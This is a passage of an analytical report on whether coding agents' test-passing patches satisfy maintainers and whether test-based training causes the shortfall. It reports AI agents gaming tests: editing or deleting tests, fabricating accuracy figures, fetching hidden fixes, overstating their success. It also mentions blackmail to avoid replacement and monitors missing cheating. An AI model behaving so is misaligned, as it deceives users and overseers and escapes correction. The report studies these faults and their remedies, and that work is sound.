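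Models also improved by the maintainers' standard over the period, though perhaps more slowly than on the tests. Applying the algebra used for the averages to the yearly changes gives growth of about 28 points a year in test scores and 18 points a year in adjusted merge rates.

According to The Decoder, METR researcher Joel Becker argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap in performance closes quickly. On that reasoning, a later model would soon perform as well by the maintainers' standard as Sonnet 4.5 did on the tests. But the later model's test results would have improved too, so the gap between the two measures could stay just as large.

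### What the review left out

Each agent had one attempt at an issue and got no reviewer comments, whereas the human patches were the final versions that the projects had merged. Many of the patches that failed only on code quality might have passed after one round of comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting and other ways of getting a model's best work could fix many of the quality problems.

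Other choices favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault its earlier review had found in all four passing patches. It also deleted debugging files the agents had left.

The maintainers reviewed the patches without the usual automated checks (continuous integration), because METR could not run these checks on the old versions of the projects. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The missing checks could have raised or lowered the acceptance rate, since they might have helped maintainers catch more breakages or made them feel safer accepting an unfamiliar change.

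All the patches came from one benchmark and one agent set-up, which tends to score lower than AI companies report for their own models. The results describe what these models produced when somebody gave them an issue and took the first answer. They are relevant to the weak version of the thesis, but they don't show that training on tests caused the faults, since METR did not compare models trained in different ways.

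### Newer models

The newest model in METR's blind review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the review using models released in 2026.

The nearest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down what a patch must do for them to merge it. A patch that misses any blocking requirement scores zero. If it meets them all, its score depends on further criteria such as style and readability. Automated tests check some of the criteria and a language model judges others, so the maintainers do not read the patches themselves.

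One task was to create a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of that warning will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocking issue, so the patch scored zero.

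Opus 4.8 scored highest at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If the same settings produced all three scores, it averaged about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and comparing them with METR's merge rates can't show whether models have improved.

FrontierCode also cannot show how much code passes its tests and is still unmergeable, because a patch can score zero for failing either kind of requirement. It has no equivalent of METR's 68% baseline for human work. Cognition sells a product in this market and keeps the tasks private, which protects them from leaking into training data but makes independent checks harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later revision, which gives zero to agents that look up solutions online, and notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has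 since moved to version 2.0. FrontierCode does show that a leading model of mid-2026 still often failed the standards that maintainers set for hard tasks.

### Security patches that only stop the crash

Better evidence about newer models comes from research on a narrower task, repairing security bugs. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collects 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Many benchmarks for this task check only whether the input that revealed the bug still crashes the program. The paper adds the tests that each project's developers wrote to accompany their own fix.

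One bug was in the programming language PHP, whose range function lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when a user gave it the number 9.9 and an empty list. The PHP developers fixed the check that had wrongly treated these inputs as text. A more defensive patch might report an error whenever either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But range is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral in quotation marks, such as 9.9 and "0", which the defensive patch rejects. The developers' new test includes this case, so only their patch passes it.

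Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs. The agents received a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the crashing input or the developers' new tests.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
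| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' existing tests gave little warning. At least 94% of every model's patches passed them.

From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 points, while the rate of stopping the crash rose by 12.5 points. These figures don't quite support Le and colleagues' claim that success on the developers' tests improved much more slowly than success at stopping the crash, although failures to stop the crash fell by more than half and failures on the developers' tests by only 30%. The share of apparent successes that were wrong also fell, from about 44% to 33%, which is some evidence that this kind of fault declines as models improve. This evidence is rough because the figures come from single runs and Opus is a more expensive line of models than Sonnet.

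In another experiment, they gave Sonnet 4.0 a short, readable program that triggered the bug for each of the 62 bugs in Go. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The program helped the agent stop the crash much more than it helped the agent restore the behaviour that the developers wanted. An evaluation that checked only for crashes would have recorded a gain of 16 successes, compared with 4 on the developers' tests.

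A similar study from the University of Maryland, *PatchBench* (2026), tested 11 agents on bugs in C and C++. Checking only whether the crash was gone inflated their success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average, which means that roughly 45% of the apparent successes were false. A quarter of the patches closely resembled the developers' historical fixes, so the agents may have remembered some answers from training. The study describes agents as exploiting the benchmark by patching the place where the program crashed instead of finding the cause. In this report's terms, that would be gaming if the agent was trying to pass the check and an omission if it mistook the symptom for the cause, but the patch alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

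The 60.7% for Opus 4.7 is not a merge rate, because maintainers would probably refuse some of the patches it counts. METR's maintainers refused many patches that had passed SWE-bench, which relies on the same kind of test. Such tests also reject some sound patches. The Northwestern study therefore compares a crude proxy with a better one, while METR compares the better proxy with human judgement.

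### Merge rates in real projects

Agents appear far more successful in everyday use. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 pull requests in which agents refactored Python code (reorganised it without intending to change what it does). Developers merged 322 of them, or 73.5%, and closed 84 without merging. The 438 came from a collection of 33,596 pull requests by five agents, 71.5% of which were merged, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026).

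Both figures mostly reflect OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 321 of the 438 refactoring pull requests and almost two-thirds of the full collection. In the full collection, developers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 65.2% for Cursor, 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. Without Codex, the overall merge rate drops to 51%.

The higher figure of 73.5% does not show that METR's adjusted 33% was too pessimistic. METR counted every issue that a model attempted, while a project's record includes only work that somebody submitted as a pull request, possibly after discarding poor attempts or correcting the code. A pull request also counts as merged however many rounds of revision it needed, whereas METR's maintainers judged the first version.

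The person who merges a pull request may not have reviewed it independently. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' and humans' work on performance problems in the same repositories. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Developers merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the humans' work among these approved pull requests. Some human authors merged their own work without anyone's approval. In the large collection, half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came in less than an hour, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which leaves little time for a careful review and several corrections.

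The type of work also differs. In the large collection, developers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Refactoring has no new feature to get wrong, while SWE-bench issues ask for a change in what the program does. Standards also vary between projects. Almukhtar and colleagues found that 129 of the merged refactoring requests introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, mostly about conventions such as line length, and 27 introduced new security warnings. Some of METR's maintainers might have sent such changes back.

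A pull request can also go unmerged without a maintainer refusing the code. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), researchers who read rejected agent pull requests found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they broke the build or the tests. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics predicted merging better than anything else they measured, for both humans and agents.

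The acceptance rate for human work depends on which code researchers sample. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports 78.9% for 199,343 human pull requests to code that sets up servers and networks. Dividing the agents' 73.5% by this figure, as METR does, would give an adjusted rate of 93%, but the result would be meaningless because the agent and human samples contain different kinds of code from different projects.

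The approval rates in *Merged, Not Measured* come closer to a fair comparison, since they cover similar work in the same repositories and require a second person's agreement. Agents' pull requests were approved about two-thirds as often as humans'. In METR's study, maintainers accepted test-passing AI patches a little under 60% as often as human ones. The similarity between the two ratios may be a coincidence, since a pull request can lack approval because nobody looked at it. But agents did much worse than people in both comparisons, a gap that the overall merge rates largely obscure.

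## Whether training on tests causes the missing quality

Maintainers' refusals show that agents' code falls short, but they don't show why. People who treat coding agents as a case of default proxy failure blame the training, and their argument has five steps:

1. Developers trained the models to pass tests.
2. Tests leave out much of what maintainers want.
3. The qualities that tests leave out are the ones that agents' code lacks.
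4. The code lacks them because of the training.
5. The models therefore failed their intended task by default, since training on a proxy was enough to produce the failure.

Most of the dispute is about the causal claim. The claims leading up to it are easier to accept, though each needs a qualification.

### What the models learned from, and what the tests missed

Published accounts suggest that developers trained recent coding models to pass tests, but not only to pass tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes test-graded tasks built from GitHub pull requests as a major source of training data for coding models. The team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that, among other things, one model was also penalised for running out of turns and for badly formatted tool calls, neither of which concerns readability, and that some tasks required secure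 code. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also learned from rewards for efficiency, readability and security. That account is second-hand, and outsiders can't check how much of the reward came from tests for any of the five models in METR's blind review.

Few dispute that tests leave a lot out. The Qwen Team writes that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent" and that the rest may lie in offline discussions, a project's history or a maintainer's unstated expectations. When Lu and colleagues had maintainers define "mergeable" for FrontierCode, the criteria included not only correct behaviour but also the quality of the patch's own tests, whether it stayed within the scope of the request, its style and its fit with the codebase.

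The claim that agents' code lacks exactly what the tests leave out is partly true by construction. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had already passed, so any real fault they found in those patches had to be one the tests missed. That pattern is therefore no evidence about training. The kind of fault is more informative, because unit tests are supposed to catch a patch that leaves the bug in place but aren't designed to measure verbosity or adherence to a project's conventions. More tests could catch an incomplete fix, but they would do little about a confusing variable name.

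### Four explanations of the same gap

Even if all of this is right, training on tests may not be the cause of the missing quality. At least four explanations fit a patch that passes its tests but that a maintainer rejects.

| Explanation | Why the code falls short | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect in training | The reward gave the model no reason to improve untested qualities | Rewarding those qualities improves them, with the same model and the same prompt |
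| Poor elicitation | The model could write mergeable code, but nobody told it what the project requires or gave it feedback | Better instructions, more attempts or reviewers' comments close the gap without retraining |
| Limited capability | The model cannot yet satisfy so many requirements at once | Faults cluster in work the model finds hard and decline as models improve, while prompting helps little |
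| Weak test suites | The tests would pass poor code from anyone | Maintainers would refuse people's unreviewed, test-passing patches about as often |

More than one of these explanations can be true. An agent trained on tests may know how to document a function and still not do it until asked. If a better prompt fixed the problem, we could rule out a lack of ability, but training could still be the reason the agent needed to be asked. Weak tests explain why poor code passes, but not why the agent wrote it. Equally weak tests could also have contributed to the neglect if developers used them as the reward in training.

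"Because of the training" could also mean either that training on tests made the code worse or only that it failed to make it better. Untested faults are older than the current training methods. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, cites an early test of GitHub's Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 generated programs had security vulnerabilities. The researchers had chosen scenarios that invite such mistakes, but Copilot then ran on a model that had learned to predict code from public repositories, with no reward for passing tests. Some of what maintainers refuse today may likewise come from the human code that models first learned to imitate. This is a problem for the claim that test-based training created the faults, but not for the weak version of the thesis, which is only that such training leaves them unrepaired unless somebody works on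 them.

### The agents in METR's studies could not see the tests

In both of METR's studies, the agents did not see the tests that would grade them. An agent can't write a lookup table like submission C for inputs it has never seen, and METR found no special-cased answers when it checked the passing patches in its 2025 sample. The faults that reviewers found are omissions like submission B's.

Two less direct forms of gaming remain possible, but neither explains the gap well. An agent might guess what the hidden tests check and write only for that. The Qwen Team's automated review of one model's training attempts labelled 8.8% of them "evaluator-aware patching", and these attempts passed slightly less often than average (56.4% against 60.0%). An agent might also reproduce the human fix from its training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. But that fix would resemble code the project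 had already merged, so a maintainer should find it acceptable.

The distinction matters here because researchers have much better evidence that reinforcement learning causes gaming than that it causes omissions.

### Evidence about gaming

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and moved R1-Zero straight to reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

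In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. Its written reasoning described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because everything DeepSeek did after the initial training differs between the two models. The sample sizes are also hard to reconcile with the results. The paper describes ten instances of six steps for each family of tasks, so a single exploit would make a family's rate 1.7%, yet it lists V3 at between 0.4% and 0.8% in every family. A discrepancy that small could not explain the 13-point gap, which appears in all four families.

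Qwen's work comes closer to showing cause and effect because it follows a model through training. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team had removed the obvious leaks from its practice repositories, including later commits that contained the fix. As reinforcement learning went on, the agent learned to get the answers anyway, by reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading its history with other commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. On manual inspection, the team found that the cheating had effectively stopped. With this block in place, the agent's average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130 during training.

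In *The Verification Horizon*, the team compared training with and without a monitor. The monitor read the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious shortcut. The team kept adding new patterns to it as new tricks appeared. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
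|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

An ordinary test score measures only the total, which was 7.7 points higher for the model that cheated, although its honest successes were 20 points lower. In the run without the monitor, the test score could keep rising while honest performance declined, and honest performance fell sharply late in training. The same monitor was used to shape the reward and to count honest successes, so any shortcut it could not recognise was counted as honest.

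This is good evidence that rewarding test results can teach a model to cheat when cheating is possible. But neither the DeepSeek comparison nor the Qwen experiments measured documentation or readability, so they aren't evidence about those qualities. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking in long coding tasks, has the same limit. Thaman found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the standard tasks, but the same model did far worse when METR's maintainers judged its code than when tests did. A developer could therefore eliminate cheating and still have an agent whose code maintainers reject.

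### Faults in runs that passed and runs that failed

METR's 2025 sample allows a small check on the capability explanation. If poor documentation and formatting came from a general lack of ability, they should be more common where the agent also got the function wrong. METR recorded five kinds of fault in 15 runs:

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
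| Inadequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, the rates are close, which is slight evidence against limited capability as the cause. But three runs out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All 15 runs also had at least three of the five faults, so the groups had little room to differ.

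Even if larger samples showed the same pattern, they would not establish training as the cause. Documentation would be equally poor in passing and failing runs if the training reward ignored it, or if the prompt never mentioned the project's documentation rules.

### Asking for better code

METR leans towards attributing many of the quality faults to poor elicitation rather than limited capability. In the 2025 study, it suggested that instructions written for each project, with good examples, might help close the gap. Its own instructions had focused on testing the solution and using version control, yet inadequate tests were the most common fault found in review, present in 14 of the 15 runs. This is a slight reason not to expect too much from instructions, although an agent told to test its work may follow the instruction by running a quick check, without adding tests that the project can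 keep.

Kadam tried the simplest form of elicitation, asking for good code, on four models. He measured the results partly with static analysers, programs that look for known kinds of fault without running the code. With one attempt per task, instructions about quality led every model to produce more maintainability issues. The instructions barely changed the code's complexity or the scores that other language models gave it.

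Choosing from several attempts worked better. Kadam let each model write four, eight or sixteen solutions and picked the best with a ranking that gave weight to the analyser's findings. On measures that the ranking did not use, this matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-revision, retrieval of outside material and review by a second agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. The models could evidently write better code than their first attempt, at least sometimes, which is hard to explain by limited capability alone. But the method required extra computation and a way to choose between attempts. METR graded first attempts, which may account for part of the gap it found.

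Elicitation may also become less effective over a long project. Kadam describes a benchmark, SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Explicit guidance about quality made the first version less verbose and better structured, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without guidance.

### Ability and weak tests

Kadam's wider comparison of 13 current models gives the capability explanation some support. Maintainability and security improved with the models' general capability, though efficiency did not. But developers also change the training from one model to the next, so better code from a newer model might come from a better reward.

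Much of code quality also doesn't depend on a model's ability to pass tests. In METR's review, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but GPT-5 did worse on quality. A difference in the ability to pass tests can't explain that gap. The companies may have rewarded different things in training, or the models may need different prompts.

Testing the weak-suite explanation would require patches that people wrote from the issue text alone, without a reviewer's help. If maintainers rejected those as often as the agents' patches, the problem would not be specific to agents. METR's human patches can't be used for this test because they were final versions, and first drafts by the same programmers would probably do worse. Some of the adjusted gap may therefore be the difference between a draft and a finished patch.

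The Qwen Team examined weak tests as a training problem. It built an automated judge that explored each practice task and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Some tasks referred to private chat discussions, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a typo. A model trained only on tasks that the judge approved did better on two SWE-bench variants and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a failed test doesn't always indicate limited ability. But all three benchmarks grade by tests, so the experiment can't show whether better-matched tests also produce code that is easier to maintain.

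### Adding quality to the reward

The most direct way to test for neglect is to change the reward and nothing else. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did this with three small open models and 200 Python problems. GRPO is the training method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. One copy of each model received rewards for correct formatting and passing tests. The other also received a reward for quality, based on faults found by a set of automatic checkers:

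quality = 1/(1 + W)

W is the sum of the faults' severity weights, which range from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. Clean code scores 1, and code with a single medium fault (weight 2.5) scores about 0.29. Quality made up 50% of the total reward, tests 30% and formatting 20%.

| Model | Quality score without and with the quality reward | Test pass rate without and with the quality reward |
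|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

A model can raise such a score just by learning to satisfy the checkers, so Robeyns and Aitchison also asked people to compare pairs of solutions from the two Qwen copies without knowing which copy wrote which. The raters preferred the quality-trained copy's solution in 78.6% of 159 pairs. In one example, that copy left out an unused import, declared the types of its inputs and handled an empty list at the start.

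This is close to the experiment required to test the weak version, with annotators in place of maintainers. The tests-only reward had left the Qwen model writing worse code than it could have learned to write without losing any correctness, so the proxy was at fault in the sense that the weak version requires. The same result shows that the fault could be repaired with checkers that take less than a second per attempt, at least where a checker can count the faults.

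The published comparison doesn't show that training on tests damaged the code, because it doesn't include the models as they were before either kind of training. A course on documentation would improve most programmers' documentation, whatever had made it poor. The models are also tiny by current standards, and they solved short, self-contained exercises, with no existing project whose conventions they could break or whose functions they could duplicate. No published study seems to have run the same comparison on a leading commercial agent with maintainers as judges.

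The repair's weights can favor quality over correctness. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no detectable faults earns 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium fault earns about 0.64. This may be why OLMo's correctness fell, an exception that Robeyns and Aitchison overlook when they conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports that models given only a quality reward wrote safer code that worked less often. As the weak version predicts, models did worse on whichever of correctness and quality the reward left out, and combining the two rewards was the remedy.

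Some quality rewards encourage the faults they are supposed to remove. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages and had another model grade the source code and screenshots. The models being trained wrote longer and longer code because length raised the grade. The team then switched to a judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking and filling in forms, and code length stayed stable. Fine-tuning a larger model on attempts chosen by this judge raised its score in human evaluation from 78 to 84, although the comparison doesn't separate the judge's effect from that of extra training.

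Verbosity, a common complaint among maintainers, may therefore come from training rather than from gaps in test suites. Kadam mentions two other possible sources. Models trained on people's preferences tend to learn that longer answers earn higher rewards, and the usual form of GRPO is biased towards length, especially in wrong answers. This form averages the penalty for a failed attempt over the attempt's length, so each word of a long failure is penalized less. No one has yet directly tested how either effect changes code quality.

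Kadam's review also gives a reason to be careful with any single automatic measure of quality. It found fixes that satisfied the analyser but not human reviewers, and models that learned to produce trivial code because it has few faults. In his own experiments, agents that revised their code in response to an analyser reduced its fault count, but a model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. Robeyns and Aitchison's result is more convincing than most of this literature because of the blinded human comparison.

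Companies that sell coding agents act as though neglect is at least part of the explanation. In describing how it trained its SWE-1.5 model, Cognition attributes verbose code and excessive error handling to rewards based only on tests, which give a model no incentive to write well. Cosine reduces the reward when a successful patch makes the code worse, for example by copying a function instead of importing it. Both companies have products to sell, and they describe their methods rather than measured results.

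The Qwen Team tested another source of reward, the reactions of its company's engineers to a coding assistant. It labelled 535,737 exchanges and trained a model to avoid behaviour that had drawn complaints. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same kind of data, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. About 57% of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the task, and another 21% were about misunderstood requests. Everything else, including any objections to style or structure, made up less than a quarter, so a reward built from users' complaints would mostly teach a model to fix what users notice while they work.

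## Whether commercial pressure corrects visible gaming

The Qwen Team's experiment with engineers' complaints shows one way in which a user's annoyance can end up changing a model. Anyone who expects the faults of coding agents to disappear needs something like this to happen across the industry. It should happen soonest with gaming, since few customers will go on paying for an agent that deletes their tests. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

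1. Users notice when an agent games its tests.
2. Gaming costs the developer business.
3. A remedy exists.
4. The remedy removes the behaviour and does not merely move it.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about coding agents, but parts of it appear in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote that the first models to receive heavy reinforcement learning had worried him enough to send his colleagues a memo. He says Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases", but he now thinks the memo aged badly. Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit, in which one model puts another into tempting situations and a third judges the response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on this audit than the Claude 4 models released four months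 earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still.

Leike credits simple interventions. For example, early models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced, so Anthropic made training data aimed at that behaviour, and the rate has been close to zero since Sonnet 4.5. He gives no separate figure for test hacking in the later models, and he doesn't mention customers. His post therefore supports the premise that remedies exist, but it isn't evidence on whether commercial pressure produces them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar trend, in which more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes that more capable systems bring.

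In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan propose that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Their proposal includes no claim that customers will force developers to make agents more reliable, although their view of AI as a "normal technology" might suggest they would defend that market argument.

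### What users notice and what it costs

Some gaming is easy to notice. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a programmer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. In the paper's experiments, some agents used tricks that leave the project looking healthy. Some created a special value that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests came out true. Others counted how often the tests had called a function and returned a different answer each time. A user who sees only that the tests pass has no reason to complain about either trick.

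Agents' reports on their own work can make gaming harder to notice. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents often overstated their success and weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. Automatic monitors read an agent's working more closely than most users do, but they still miss some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had language models read the records of agents that had cheated, the models caught 86–89% of the cases on short programming puzzles but only 42–65% on tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent edits several files.

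Gaming can cost a developer business. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls freedom from supervision the sales pitch for highly capable agents, and a customer who catches an agent cheating has to start supervising it again. But a customer who believed the pitch has stopped checking the agent's work, and so is less likely to catch it cheating.

Developers also have a reason to fight gaming that doesn't depend on customers. The Qwen Team's model solved fewer tasks legitimately when it was free to cheat, so a company that ignores gaming may get a less capable product without realising it. This pressure seems more dependable than customer complaints, though it only works on a company that checks how its models pass tests.

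### Models that gamed less than their predecessors

Gaming rates vary so much with the task and the instructions that comparing models across different tests is close to meaningless. Thaman ran 13 models on the same tasks, each in a standard version and a harder one. These are the rates for eight of them:

| Model | Took a shortcut, standard tasks | Took a shortcut, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 0.6% | 3.4% |
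| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Anthropic's rate rose with 3.7 Sonnet and fell to zero on the standard tasks by the end of that year, which fits Leike's account. Thaman attributes the difference to training style and places 3.7 Sonnet closer to models trained mainly by reinforcement learning for reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer would correct the behaviour by changing the training. OpenAI's rate rose from GPT-4o to o3, but the newest OpenAI models in the comparison date from April 2025, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI then corrected the behaviour.

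All 13 models gamed more often on the harder tasks, and the average rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to mean much individually. The harder tasks had the same shortcuts as the standard ones, but larger data, false leads and tighter limits on time and memory. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Models may therefore look corrected partly because the standard tasks were easy enough to do honestly.

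In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. One task was to write a function that counts certain integers. The right answer for one set of inputs was 2, but the altered test required 3. In another version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. The instructions told agents to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

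On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both cheated less than 3.7 Sonnet, so this test also shows some correction at Anthropic. OpenAI's models improved less, and by these figures GPT-5 cheated slightly more than the older o3. The agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed, and Zhong and colleagues found that this kind of feedback increased cheating. But even after the correction, Opus 4.1 cheated on half the tasks, which leaves plenty of cheating for customers to notice.

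### Remedies outside the model

A company can also reduce gaming without retraining anything. Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, tightened the rules for what counted as a valid submission and verified each step of a task separately. The average rate of shortcuts dropped from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures suit a developer's own training and evaluation better than a customer's project, where a programmer usually wants the agent to read the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents did worse on the ordinary tasks.

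Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the honest success rate and prevented the Claude models' main form of cheating, which was editing tests, but it did little about other forms. Giving agents a way to give up greatly reduced cheating by some models. When Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a short message asking for human help if they found an error in the task, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The instruction made much less difference to Opus 4.1.

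Asking an agent not to cheat gives erratic results. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Rogero reproduces results that METR published in June 2025, in which the rate of gaming stayed at 80% after researchers added "Please do not cheat" to the original prompt. Asking for only the methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. Remedies evidently exist, but one that works for one model on one kind of task may do very little elsewhere.

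### Gray Swan's comparison

The widest recent comparison is the reward-hacking benchmark in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched in late 2026. The benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios, ran 20 models on them, and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, adds figures for several models beyond the newest ones on the tracker's front page.

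| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest rates show that a developer can sell a leading model that seldom cheats, at least in these scenarios. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5. A score of 0.8% could mean that the model cheated in 20% of the runs of a single scenario. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see a much higher rate than the average in the table.

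The highest cheating rates are a serious problem for the market argument. xAI and Google sell to many of the same customers as OpenAI and Anthropic, and anyone who tries these agents can see how they behave. If commercial pressure were enough to correct visible gaming quickly, no major developer should have been selling an agent that cheated in more than half of its runs when competitors had kept theirs below 5%.

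A believer in the market could answer that some companies correct gaming more slowly than others. Google's figures give this some support. Its two Gemini 4 models, which Gray Swan added in November 2026, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September. But Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so the difference could reflect the size of the model or the money spent on it rather than a correction. Buyers of cheap models may also care more about price than about occasional cheating, so commercial pressure there may stay weak.

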